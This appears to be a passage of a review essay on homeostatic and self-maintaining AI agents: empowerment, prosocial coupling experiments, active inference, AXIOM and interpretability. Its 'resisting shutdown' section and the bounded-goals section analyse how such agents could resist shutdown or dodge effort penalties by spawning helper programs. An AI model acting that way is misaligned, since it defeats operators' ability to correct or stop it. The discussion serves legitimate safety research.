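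Some evidence supports the second expectation. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) describes a network that classifies handwritten digits, in which the digits can speed up or slow down the network's learning. When the relationship between images and labels changed over time, this network adapted better, and its advantage was greatest when the changes came fastest. But the network has no body, and the result concerns adaptability rather than predictability. A network whose learning rate depends on what it encounters is, if anything, harder to predict than one with a fixed rate.

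*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Damasio co-wrote, explicitly connects self-maintenance to understanding. It describes two conditions that all organisms face. First, an organism is part of its environment, so events can damage its senses, its limbs and whatever produces its decisions. Second, unless it keeps working against the drift, it drifts towards states from which it cannot recover. The names for these conditions, being-in-the-world and being-towards-death, come from the philosopher Martin Heidegger.

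Most simulated agents meet the first condition only weakly and don't meet the second. A run may end when the agent starves, but the program then resets and the agent starts again. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent *mortal* only if it can enter a terminal state, one that no reset will undo. They treat this as the extreme case of irreversibility. Opening a glass jar is easy to undo and smashing it is hard to undo, but no amount of time or energy can bring an agent back from a terminal state.

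Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent that faced these conditions from the start would develop drives out of the same predicament as people, so people would find it easier to understand. If developers instead build very capable systems first, the systems' motives may, in their view, be "fundamentally alien" because the systems lack needs. This could be true even if the pessimists are right that a machine's needs would give it unfamiliar categories.

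They also predict that a mortal agent that has experienced irreversible losses will be cautious about drastic actions. That caution would make the agent easier to predict in the cases that matter most. However, the agent would learn it from its own losses. A robot that wipes a hospital's records does irreversible harm to the hospital, but the robot may have just as many options as before.

### Empowerment

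To turn these ideas into something a machine could pursue, Christov-Moore and colleagues use *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the concept, defines it as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register. If $A$ is a sequence of actions and $S_\tau$ is the state $\tau$ steps later, the empowerment of a starting state $s_0$ is

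$$\mathcal{E}(s_0) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S_\tau \mid s_0)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that the actions carry about the later state, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions of actions. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of $N$ distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of $\log_2 N$ bits (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026). An agent whose actions make no difference has zero empowerment.

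For example, a robot on a tiled floor can move one tile north, south, east or west:

| Situation | Outcomes the robot can choose between | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor, one move | 4 | 2 bits |
| Open floor, two moves | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner, one move (two directions blocked) | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Ice, where it slides at random whatever it does | None | 0 bits |
| Dead battery | None | 0 bits |

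The robot on ice may end up in any of four places, but it cannot influence which one. The robot with a dead battery is in a terminal state, where every action leads to the same result.

Christov-Moore and colleagues infer that agents with more empowerment will generally be better at staying alive, because they have more ways to avoid terminal states. This depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a robot at the top of a staircase can move to three safe tiles or fall. The fall counts as a fourth distinguishable outcome, so the robot's one-move empowerment is 2 bits, compared with 1.58 bits in a safe corner with three possible outcomes. The robot would not step off, since it would have no empowerment at the bottom, but it would rate the edge above the corner. Over longer horizons the edge's advantage shrinks, because every sequence that begins with the fall ends in the same state. Christov-Moore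 and colleagues accept that the horizon makes a large difference, and they want agents to maximise empowerment over several timescales at once.

The designer also has to decide which components of the future state the agent seeks to control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a version in which a matrix selects these components. Two agents would have the same formula but quite different aims if one agent's matrix selected only its own position and the other's also selected the position of a nearby person.

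### From empowerment to causal models and care

Christov-Moore and colleagues expect agents that maximise long-term empowerment to learn causal models. A memorised rule such as "turn left at the red door" stops working when someone repaints the door, but a model of what doors do remains useful. The agent's model would also have to include the agent itself, because its plans depend on whether its sensors are accurate and its motors still work. If so, researchers who look inside such an agent should find representations of both its own condition and its surroundings.

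Regard for others is supposed to follow in two ways. First, other agents can widen or narrow the futures that an agent can reach, so the agent may benefit from keeping them in good condition. Second, Christov-Moore and colleagues think that an agent learns what belongs to itself partly from what it can reliably predict and coordinate with. A reliable enough partner could become part of what the agent treats as itself, and the agent would then protect the partner's options along with its own.

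Neither route clearly leads to care. Suppose a robot can reach four rooms, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. A person who will unlock any of four more rooms on request raises this to eight rooms, or 3 bits. Another person puts the robot in a random room whatever it does, which lowers its empowerment to 0. Both people act freely, but the robot has more empowerment when the first can act and the second cannot. So a robot that maximises empowerment would favour people who respond predictably to it, which is different from favouring people's freedom or welfare. A person can also be reliable and well coordinated with a machine because it has left them no choice, so the boundary argument has the same weakness.

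Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents may restrict others for short-term gain, but argue that this is often a bad strategy when agents depend on one another and losses are irreversible, because cooperation gives agents more possible futures than coercion does. Their argument is plausible for a robot that needs people to repair it, but offers little reassurance about one that can repair itself.

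### The food-sharing experiments

The most direct evidence about care comes from Man's experiments with Naoto Yoshida in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024). The simplest environment is based on studies of capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh. One simulated agent, the possessor, has food, while the other, the partner, has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy becomes low with probability 0.1 at each step unless the agent is fed. At every step the possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes the food, which makes the partner's energy high. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends and the environment resets.

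The possessor's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions. In the first, the possessor had only its own drive. In the second, it could also observe the partner's energy. In the third, it could not observe the partner's energy, but half of the partner's drive was added to its own:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\, D_{\text{partner}}$$

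The fourth condition combined observation with this coupling.

Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. If the possessor eats, its own drive stays at 0.05. If it passes the food, its energy has a one in ten chance of becoming low, so its expected drive is about 0.35. Without coupling, eating is therefore better. With coupling, passing is better, because eating leaves the partner low and gives a total drive of about 1.55, while passing gives an expected total of about 0.37.

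The trained agents behaved accordingly. Without coupling, they rarely passed food, whether or not they could observe the partner's need. With coupling, both agents stayed in good condition for long periods. Possessors that could not see the partner's energy passed food often, apparently oversupplying the partner as a precaution, while those that could see it were more selective.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the 2025 version of the study, adds a harder test where the possessor must infer the partner's need from outward signs. A fixed network turns each agent's energy into a five-number "expression" that the other can see. The possessor trains a decoder on its own expressions, whose causes it knows, and then applies the decoder to the partner's. Yoshida and Man ran this test in a corridor with food at one end and the partner trapped at the other, so the possessor had to carry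 food across. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived. Ranges cover the results with the partner's expression presented raw and decoded.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Observation and coupling | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

A partner that starts at its set value and never eats would last about 333 steps, so observation alone did no better than leaving the partner unfed. The coupled results vary widely between runs, and Yoshida and Man did not expect an untrained decoder to help at all. They suggest the effect may be related to energy being a continuous variable in this environment.

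Christov-Moore and colleagues cite these experiments as support for the idea that care emerges when the self expands to include others. But here the designers created that expansion by writing the partner's drive into the possessor's reward, and Yoshida and Man themselves conclude that helping requires some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis. The agents did learn how to help. In a third environment, where both agents could move around, one of them collected food and brought it back to a partner that had run too low on energy to move, a sequence nobody had programmed.

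Nor do the experiments rule out care that arises from mutual dependence. In the third environment, accidents sometimes immobilised an agent until its partner fed it, so each had some reason to keep the other alive. Yet no helping appeared without coupling. The incentive was weak, though. An agent had only about a 5% chance of an accident in the next 100 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its face value. The partner's death ended the run, but an agent with a drive-reduction reward loses little or nothing when a run ends, as the shutdown calculation showed. The agents weren't mortal in Christov-Moore and colleagues' sense either, because the environment reset after every failure. A fair test would use longer horizons, frequent need for help and losses that no reset could undo. (Christov-Moore and colleagues also mention an agent that helped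 a simulated pet without any explicit goal of doing so, but only when its representation included the pet's states.)

The decoder experiment bears on intelligibility as well as care. The possessor could read its partner's condition because both agents used exactly the same network to turn energy into expressions. People and robots do not share a predicament this closely, so a person who tried to read a robot's condition from their own experience would be relying on what they had learned from a different body.

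### Goals with a stopping point

Another argument for homeostatic machines is that their goals are bounded. An agent rewarded for keeping a tank at 100 litres has a reason to stop pumping at 100, whereas one rewarded for every litre it pumps always has a reason to pump more. If a homeostatic agent has several such goals and the penalty grows with the square of each deviation, it also has a reason to attend to whichever need it has neglected most. Reducing a deviation from 4 to 3 lowers the penalty by 7, while reducing one from 1 to 0 lowers it by only 1. Once everything is in range, the agent can stop acting, and people can predict its behaviour more easily because it does less.

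However, an agent with a modest target may still put great effort into meeting it. Suppose the tank is full but has a 1% chance of losing all its water. The expected squared deviation is $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$, so the agent can still gain by guarding the tank or hoarding spare water, and each further halving of the risk brings another gain. Designers could penalize effort, so that at some point extra protection isn't worth it. But a capable agent might get around this by starting a second program that does the work without the penalty. Having other needs would restrain the agent somewhat, because resources it uses to protect the tank can't go to those needs.

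The bound can also disappear when designers add a task. Candia-Rivera's formula for combining a task with self-maintenance defines the agent's reward as its task reward minus a weighted penalty for internal deviations. Subtraction alone does not prevent success at the task from making up for severe internal instability, though Candia-Rivera suggests that the formula may do so. If an agent damages itself to earn a task reward of 60 and the weighted penalty is 50, it still gains 10. Preventing this would require a cap on the task reward or a hard limit on internal deviations, and Candia-Rivera's full architecture includes a layer that puts stability first.

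The argument does not apply to agents that maximise empowerment, because empowerment has no set value to return to. Each doubling of the number of outcomes an agent can choose between adds one bit of empowerment, whether from 2 to 4 or from 1,024 to 2,048. So the agent that Christov-Moore and colleagues describe combines a bounded need to stay in working order with an open-ended reason to gain control over its surroundings. Someone who favours homeostatic machines because their goals are bounded should be wary of this design.

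### What familiar drives can predict

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) takes a position between the optimists and the pessimists. It is about artificial general intelligence, meaning autonomous agents that can cope with almost any situation. Minai thinks such agents would need their own drives, including self-preservation, and that the autonomy and creativity that made them useful would also enable them to deceive and disobey. Minai therefore considers perfect alignment impossible and thinks developers can at most aim for *bounded alignment*, where an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. Minai also thinks a fully explainable agent is no more realistic than a fully explainable human being.

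Minai nevertheless recommends making agents more like animals in their drives, architecture and representations, so that people and agents can form workable ideas of each other's minds. Even without knowing what it is like to be a bird or a bee, people understand why a bird flies away when approached or a bee stings when swatted at, because they too run from danger and fight back when attacked.

These examples support the claim that familiar drives help people predict what an agent will seek. They do not show that familiar drives reveal how the agent represents the world, and Minai notes that decades of research on rats and chimpanzees have given only limited insight into their minds. Two robots might both reach their charger reliably, one because it has learned the charger's position on a floor plan and the other because it has learned to head for the green lamp above it. If their owner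 moves the charger and the lamp to another room, the first robot will drive to the old spot and the second will look for the lamp. Someone who knows only that the robots need energy can predict that they will seek the charger, but not where they will go.

It can even be uncertain whether an agent will explore more or less as its internal condition worsens. Candia-Rivera describes two possible rules. Under the first, the agent sticks more closely to its best-known option. Under the second, it explores more, as an animal might when food is scarce. In Candia-Rivera's formula, a "temperature" sets how random the agent's choices are. Suppose a robot short of energy values a familiar charger at 1 and an unexplored corridor at 0. It would choose the charger 88% of the time if the first rule had lowered its temperature to 0.5, but only 62% of the time if the second had raised it to 2. Both responses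 resemble animal behaviour, so an observer would have to know which rule the designer chose to predict how low energy would affect the robot's choices.

Some of the drives may not be familiar either. Low charge resembles hunger and an overheating motor resembles a fever, but Candia-Rivera's list of possible internal variables also includes statistics on prediction errors and the stability of the system's internal states, which have no obvious counterpart in human bodily experience. Candia-Rivera also cautions that machines with such variables have computational proxies for concern, not the concern of a living thing. This weakens the claim that people and machines would understand each other because they face the same predicament.

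Christov-Moore and colleagues' design could also make prediction harder. They propose that an agent should be under *stress* when it expects its condition to deteriorate and cannot fix the problem quickly. Stress would signal that the agent's world model or behaviour needs revision, and severe stress would allow deeper changes. These changes may help the agent survive, but an interpretation that researchers had checked under normal conditions could become out of date during an emergency, when operators would most need it.

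### The risk of resisting shutdown

Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. The risk is greater for their agent than for one that earns reward only by reducing its drive, because that kind of agent may have nothing to gain by continuing. Shutdown reduces an agent's empowerment to zero, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to avoid shutdown whenever it has any influence left. Even a shutdown that people could reverse seems to count as terminal, since Christov-Moore and colleagues judge terminal states by what the agent itself can still do.

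They reply first that an agent powerful enough to reshape the world but with no stake in it may be more dangerous. This may be true, but it compares two risks without reducing either, and a machine without a stake in the world may also have less reason to resist being switched off. They also reply that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share priorities with people, but none of the experiments they cite tests this. Minai is more pessimistic about off switches, and expects them to be both futile and counterproductive in autonomous agents that learn continuously. Minai would rely on values that agents learn in stages from the beginning, as children do, but accepts that these can fail under stress.

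Based on the coupling experiments, a designer could make an agent share its operator's priorities by adding the operator's needs to the agent's drive. With the weight Yoshida and Man used, the agent would value the operator's needs half as much as its own. If shutdown reduced the agent's reward by 100 units, it would accept shutdown only when this kept the operator from losing more than 200. A designer could raise the weight, but whether the off switch worked would still depend on the agent's estimate of how badly the operator needed to use it.

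## Making the representations readable by design

Both pessimists and optimists about self-maintaining machines assume that people will have to make sense of whatever internal states training produces. Other researchers think a different architecture could avoid much of this problem. In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) traces the opacity of neural networks to the way engineers build them. A network consists of a huge number of similar units, usually with far more adjustable parameters than its task requires, and training tunes them together without dividing the network into parts that do separate jobs. Most engineered systems have such parts. A mechanic can inspect a car's brakes, and replace them if they fail, without understanding its fuel pump. Erden argues that networks are hard to control, as well as hard to understand, because engineers can't remove or modify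 a component in this way.

### Active inference and free energy

*Active inference*, a framework from neuroscience, could supply a more readable architecture for self-maintaining machines. It describes a self-maintaining system as one that keeps its observations close to those it expects and prefers. A fish expects to be in water, so finding itself on land is surprising as well as dangerous. The *surprise* of an observation $o$ is $-\ln p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability that the system's model assigns to it. Surprise is 0 for an observation with a probability of 1 and about 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01.

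To work out $p(o)$, the system needs a *generative model*, which specifies how hidden states of the world, $s$, produce observations. An exact calculation would add up the contributions of every possible hidden state, and there are usually too many of them. Active inference therefore uses *variational free energy*, which is easier to calculate. Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026), in *JAXbounce*, a test environment for active inference agents, use essentially this form:

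$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[-\ln p(o \mid s)\big]$$

Here $p(s)$ is the system's belief about the hidden state before the observation and $q(s)$ is its belief afterwards. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new belief has moved from the old one. The second term, in which $p(o \mid s)$ is the probability of the observation if the hidden state is $s$, is large when the states the system now considers likely would rarely produce what it observed. To keep $F$ low, the system has to explain the observation without changing its earlier belief more than necessary.

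Rearranging the formula shows how free energy relates to surprise:

$$F = -\ln p(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big]$$

The last term is the distance between the system's belief and the one that Bayes' theorem gives. It is never negative, so $F$ is never lower than the surprise, and the two are equal when the system holds the Bayesian belief. The system can lower $F$ by revising its belief or by acting so that its next observations are less surprising.

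Suppose an agent's model has two hidden states, "food near" and "food far", each with a prior probability of 0.5. The agent notices a smell with probability 0.9 if food is near and 0.2 if food is far. The overall probability of a smell is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$, so a smell has a surprise of $-\ln 0.55 = 0.598$. After a smell, the Bayesian belief in "near" is $0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82$. The table compares this belief with two alternatives.

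| Belief in "near" after the smell | Change of belief | Misfit | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no revision) | 0 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| 0.82 (Bayesian) | 0.219 | 0.379 | 0.598 |
| 1.00 (certainty) | 0.693 | 0.105 | 0.799 |

An agent that keeps its old belief explains the smell poorly, while one that becomes certain changes its belief more than a single smell justifies. The Bayesian belief has the lowest free energy, which equals the surprise. If the agent had noticed no smell, its belief in "near" would have fallen to 0.11.

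A person can inspect every number in this model because a designer named the states and wrote down the probabilities. If the agent walks past food, an engineer can look up its belief in "near". If that belief is too low, the engineer can check whether the prior or one of the smell probabilities is wrong. The engineer can also set the belief to 0.99 and watch whether the agent approaches.

The agent also needs preferences to choose actions. Active inference expresses these as another probability distribution over observations, instead of a separate reward. Kaul and colleagues' agents, which play a version of the video game Pong, prefer to observe the bat hitting the ball. A self-maintaining agent might instead have a normal distribution over its energy reading, centred on a set value of 10 with a standard deviation of 2. The surprise of a reading $o$ under this distribution is a constant plus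 $(o - 10)^2/8$, so the surprise is 2 higher for a reading of 6 than for a reading of 10. Apart from the constant and the division by 8, this is Keramati and Gutkin's drive for a single variable with $n = 2$ and $m = 1$.

The agent picks the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*, a score that is also lower for plans expected to provide information. In the food example, checking for a smell reduces the agent's uncertainty by 0.28 on average, in the same units as the table. The agent therefore has a reason to sniff before it moves, even though sniffing adds no energy. Anyone with access to the model can calculate this incentive, although it doesn't appear in the drive formula.

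None of this makes a system readable unless engineers actually build the generative model. Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* that one can always describe an agent that survives as minimising free energy. That includes bacteria and the neurons in a dish that researchers have trained with predictable and unpredictable stimulation, but nobody can look up a labelled state in either. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) warns that people who describe systems as if they literally perform inference may be confusing a model of the system with the system itself.

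### Machines that report on their own beliefs

Albarracin and colleagues, who all list an affiliation with the company VERSES, propose building AI systems around explicit generative models. They claim that this "dissolves the explainability problem", because people have direct access to the system's beliefs and can see from the labels what each factor contributes. They add that people must be fluent in how these models work.

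They also want the system to explain itself, using a model with three levels. The first level forms beliefs about the world and selects actions. The second takes the first level's beliefs as its data and controls attention, and the third tracks where attention is directed. In the food example, the first level might hold a belief of 0.82 that food is near, while the second infers that this belief rests mostly on smell and gives smell more weight. A language model would then put the system's beliefs and reasons into ordinary words.

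Albarracin and colleagues' design is a proposal, although they cite an earlier simulated system that could report its emotional states. The weak point is the language model that reports the agent's beliefs, because they consider it a black box. It could report that the agent is sure there is food nearby when the agent gives this a probability of only 0.82. An auditor could catch the error by comparing the report with that number. An ordinary language model that describes its own reasoning may have no such number to check against.

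### AXIOM

Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, tried to keep a readable structure while letting the system learn most of its contents. AXIOM, which VERSES developed, learns to play simple video games from the images on the screen. It does not maintain itself, because it has no internal variables to regulate and what it prefers is points. Its world model has four parts:

- The first groups pixels into objects, each with a position, colour and shape.
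- The second sorts objects into types by colour and shape.
- The third is a library of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing. Each motion is a linear rule for getting from an object's present state to its next one.
- The fourth predicts the reward and which motion each object will follow, based on the object's type, the nearest other object and the agent's action.

Each part adds a component when none of its existing components explains new data well enough. Every 500 frames, AXIOM also tests whether it can merge components of the fourth part. For example, it might start with a separate component for each time it lost points because a ball hit the bottom of the screen, then merge them into a general rule.

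Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two agents based on neural networks, BBF and Google DeepMind's DreamerV3, on ten games that they had designed. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn a game. They state that AXIOM's average score was higher than or on par with both in every game, but in their results AXIOM scored below both on Cross and Drive. VERSES (2025) announced that AXIOM had beaten DreamerV3 by 60% on a normalised score, and cited an outside validation by the consultancy Soothsayer Analytics. For that validation, reported in *Verses' AXIOM*, Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025) reran AXIOM and DreamerV3 ten times on each game. The table gives average total reward for five of the games.

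| Game | AXIOM, original | DreamerV3, original | AXIOM, rerun | DreamerV3, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 6 | 209 | 3 |
| Gold | 190 | −21 | 190 | −18 |
| Impact | 189 | 168 | 188 | 204 |
| Drive | −49 | −45 | −49 | −39 |
| Cross | −68 | −27 | −67 | −29 |

The rerun supports the original scores, including AXIOM's large leads on Hunt and Gold. The order reversed on Impact, but scores on that game varied widely between runs. The validation's independence is less clear. VERSES supplied the code, and the validation report lists one of its three preparers as a research assistant at VERSES, although the company's announcement places that person at Soothsayer. The rerun measured rewards and speed, not whether people could read the model.

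Heins and colleagues' main evidence of readability is a set of pictures that project AXIOM's internal states back onto the screen. The pictures show where AXIOM predicts objects will move and which areas it associates with reward or punishment. In one game, a punishment cluster lies along the bottom of the screen, where the player would miss the ball. The pictures are easy to follow, but they do not show that seeing them helps people predict AXIOM's play.

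In a more convincing experiment, the experimenters changed the colours of the objects halfway through a run. AXIOM treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved, so its performance dropped slightly before it recovered. The experimenters could prevent this by making AXIOM identify types from shape alone and then match the recoloured objects to their old types. Erden thinks engineers can't make this kind of repair inside an ordinary network.

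Active inference may not explain most of AXIOM's scores. When Heins and colleagues removed the term that rewards gaining information, the average score rose in eight of the ten games, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. When they removed the merging step instead, the score fell from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt. The way AXIOM organises its model of objects seems to have mattered more than the reward for gaining information.

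VERSES has since moved on to harder problems. Its *Active Inference Research* lists work on robots in Habitat, a benchmark from Meta. The company was also applying AXIOM to the ARC-AGI-3 challenge by February 2026, according to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary* (2026). Both accounts come from the company itself.

### Explaining the world without acting in it

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes without pursuing goals in the world. It would combine a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions and gives a probability for each answer.

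Bengio and colleagues would have their Scientist AI consider several theories at once to avoid overconfidence. Suppose a robot proposes an action, and the Scientist AI has two theories about what will happen. The first has a probability of 0.9 and gives a 1% chance of serious harm. The second has a probability of 0.1 and gives a 50% chance. The overall risk is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.059$, or 5.9%. If the operator's limit is 5%, the action is too risky, although a system that relied only on the most probable theory would have allowed it. Bengio and colleagues suggest using this check as a guardrail on AI agents that other people build.

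They expect the theories to be readable, like those of human science. The system would present an explanation as a summary, and a person or another AI could ask it to justify any step in more detail, much as scientists question one another in peer review. To keep its answers from influencing events, it could make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist. An election forecast made this way could not take into account its own effect on voters.

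The 2025 paper's research plan relies on neural networks to approximate the inference machine. Someone might therefore understand both theories about the robot without being able to tell why the system gave one of them a probability of 0.9. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training objective has a single best solution, which the network should approach more closely as computing power increases. This is an argument for the accuracy of the probabilities, but it doesn't show that people will understand how the network arrived at them.

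The proposal also does not help anyone read the representations of a self-maintaining machine. A robot that has to recharge itself must act in the world, so it could not be a Scientist AI, though it could use one as a guardrail.

### When a label stops matching its state

In the food example, the designer supplied the names of the states and all the probabilities. Suppose the designer supplies only the names and lets the agent learn how likely a smell is in each state. The agent might learn 0.9 for "near" and 0.2 for "far", or the reverse. Both versions give a smell an overall probability of 0.55 and a surprise of 0.598, so no record of smells can distinguish them. In the reversed version, the belief in "near" after a smell is 0.18 instead of 0.82. If the agent also learns the rest of its model, it will behave identically in both versions, but anyone who trusts the labels will misread one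 of them.

Minimising free energy does not attach names to states, so the designer has to fix at least one link between each state and the world. AXIOM's designers did this for position, colour and shape, but not for the library of motions. A rule that AXIOM cannot change links those three properties to pixels. Labels for motions, such as "ball in free flight", are the researchers' descriptions of what a component appears to do, and they could be wrong.

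Kaul and colleagues' Pong agents show another way to attach names. One agent sees only an image, which a neural network trained in advance turns into four named numbers: two coordinates for the ball, one for the bat and one for contact between them. This makes the agent's beliefs readable, but they depend on an unreadable network. If a corrupted image leads the network to misplace the ball, the numbers labelled as the ball's position will still look normal. Kaul and colleagues also warn that an agent can trust its observations too much if it wrongly believes they are free of noise.

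Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, give a precise test of whether labels are right. Let $m$ be the model, $h$ the reasoning of the person who reads it, and $\tau$ the translation from the model's terms into the person's. The model is interpretable to that person if, for every input $x$,

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))$$

A person should reach the same answer whether they translate the model's output or translate its input and work out the answer themselves. In one example, a model takes two yes-or-no features of a digit, which a person translates as "one" and "red", and an output of 1 translates as "even". When the features translate as "not one, not red", the model outputs 1. The person knows that the digit is a zero, so they also conclude that it is even.

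A translation can pass this test on every training example and fail on the next input. Checking every input is rarely possible, because even 100 black-or-white pixels have $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$. Barbiero and colleagues therefore recommend models that first reduce the input to a small set of concepts and compute the answer only from those. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations to check. This works only if the concepts contain all the information relevant to the task and the translation of each concept is sound, meaning that it picks out the same objects in both vocabularies.

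If the concepts leave out something that the task requires, a label can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a network has to score how red a digit is, and a later stage has to decide from that score alone whether the digit is even. Redness does not determine this, so training favours a network that puts the missing information into the score:

| Digit | "Red" score | Later stage's answer |
|---|---|---|
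| Red, even | 0.95 | Even |
| Red, odd | 0.90 | Odd |
| Not red, even | 0.10 | Even |
| Not red, odd | 0.05 | Odd |

Anyone who counts a score above 0.5 as red will be right every time. But if an operator lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.90, expecting the network to treat the digit as slightly less red, the network changes its answer from "even" to "odd". The score encodes a second concept that is not in its label. The designers could prevent this by rounding each score to 0 or 1, but the later stage could not then do its task.

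### What readable structure costs

Barbiero and colleagues state that interpretable models now perform about as well as opaque ones. How far this extends to agents that learn to act is less certain. AXIOM's built-in assumptions clearly helped it on Hunt and Gold, but its designers had also built the games around single-coloured objects that move smoothly and interact only occasionally. The comparison also stopped at 10,000 steps. Heins and colleagues confirmed that the neural-network agents eventually improved on the games where they were still doing no better than chance at that point, so the results mainly show that AXIOM learns faster. They leave more complex games, such as Atari titles and Minecraft, to future work, and regard having to engineer AXIOM's assumptions by hand as a limitation.

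Adding more human knowledge can raise scores. AXIOM's average score improved in nine of the ten games when the researchers set the distance at which objects start to affect each other by hand, but they had to tune it separately for each game. A robot in a house would need many more such settings.

Most other active inference agents work in even simpler worlds. Earlier Pong experiments used grids as small as 5 by 6 squares, according to Kaul and colleagues. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* reports that critics doubt whether active inference can match reinforcement learning on complex problems, though its supporters argue it needs less data.

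Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested a fully readable system with no neural network, which solves abstract visual puzzles by searching for short programs that explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, for less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle. Combined with a neural-network solver that had won the previous year's contest, but that people cannot fully read, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The two figures come from different sets of puzzles, so the gap between them does not measure exactly what the network added. Case and Danger conclude that the combination is better than either part alone.

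How much this design would hinder a self-maintaining machine would depend on whether its designers had named the distinctions it needs. Suppose the designers of the delivery robot, which has to keep its motors cool, give it states for carpet, gravel and ramps but none for surfaces that heat the motors. If each state can only be on or off, the robot may fail to slow down on a surface that heats its motors but fits none of the names. If the states can take intermediate values, its "carpet" score may also come to reflect heat. The designers could solve both problems by adding a state for motor heat, but they would first have to notice that it was missing.

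## Does self-maintenance require a model of the world?

A machine might not need to represent its surroundings to maintain itself, although designers who label its internal states and researchers who probe for them both assume that such representations exist. For example, the robot that finds its charger by heading for the lamp above it could have light sensors that drive its motors directly. It would then stay charged without any internal state that records where the charger is. Researchers would find no map to read, but they could still predict the robot's behavior well from its wiring. But if self-maintenance always required a world model, every successful self-maintaining machine would contain one, and the remaining problem would be to find and understand it.

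### Conant and Ashby's theorem

The best-known argument that regulation requires a model comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The paper concludes that successful regulators must make models, and that a brain, as a regulator for its owner's survival, must learn by forming models of its environment, but the proof supports a much weaker conclusion.

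In their set-up, a system's state and a regulator's response together determine an outcome. They count regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy. An outcome with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that never changes has an entropy of 0.

Suppose a robot has a fan that cools its motors. When the motors are hot, the robot sometimes runs the fan, which brings them back to normal, and sometimes leaves it off, which lets them overheat. This robot cannot be optimal, because shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one lowers the entropy of the outcomes (from 1 bit at 50–50 to 0.97 at 60–40, for instance). An optimal regulator must get the same outcome every time the system is in a given state, though several responses may achieve this, such as medium and high fan speeds. Keeping only one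 of those responses for each state gives a function from states of the system to responses, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

A robot that chose at random between medium and high would regulate just as well without being a model in this sense. Conant and Ashby accept that such regulators exist and call them unnecessarily complex. The function can also be constant. If the robot worked in a cold store, where leaving the fan off always kept the motors at the same temperature, "always off" would count as a model of the motors. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and does not accept a fixed rule for choosing actions as meaningful evidence of a model. Low entropy also doesn't mean that the outcome is good, since a robot whose motors always overheat has an outcome entropy of 0. The proof doesn't use memory, prediction or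 learning either, although the conclusion about brains is supposed to concern them.

Conant and Ashby's own example of homeostasis comes closer to prediction. A centre in a cow's brain generates more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, its skin senses the cold first, and its temperature rises without an initial drop. Conant and Ashby consider this kind of regulation better because a regulator that waits for errors always leaves some variation. The cow behaves as if it knew that cold air leads to cold blood. But a nerve from the skin to the muscles and liver would produce the same response, and calling that nerve a model of the weather doesn't seem to add anything.

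The strong reading of Conant and Ashby's theorem is still in use. In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) take the theorem to mean that a regulator must contain a good approximation of the system, and they want to use it as a tool for designing AI. They describe regulation as a one-to-one mapping between the states of the system and those of the regulator. The theorem does not require this, since its mapping may send every state of the system to the same response.

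### Robots without representations

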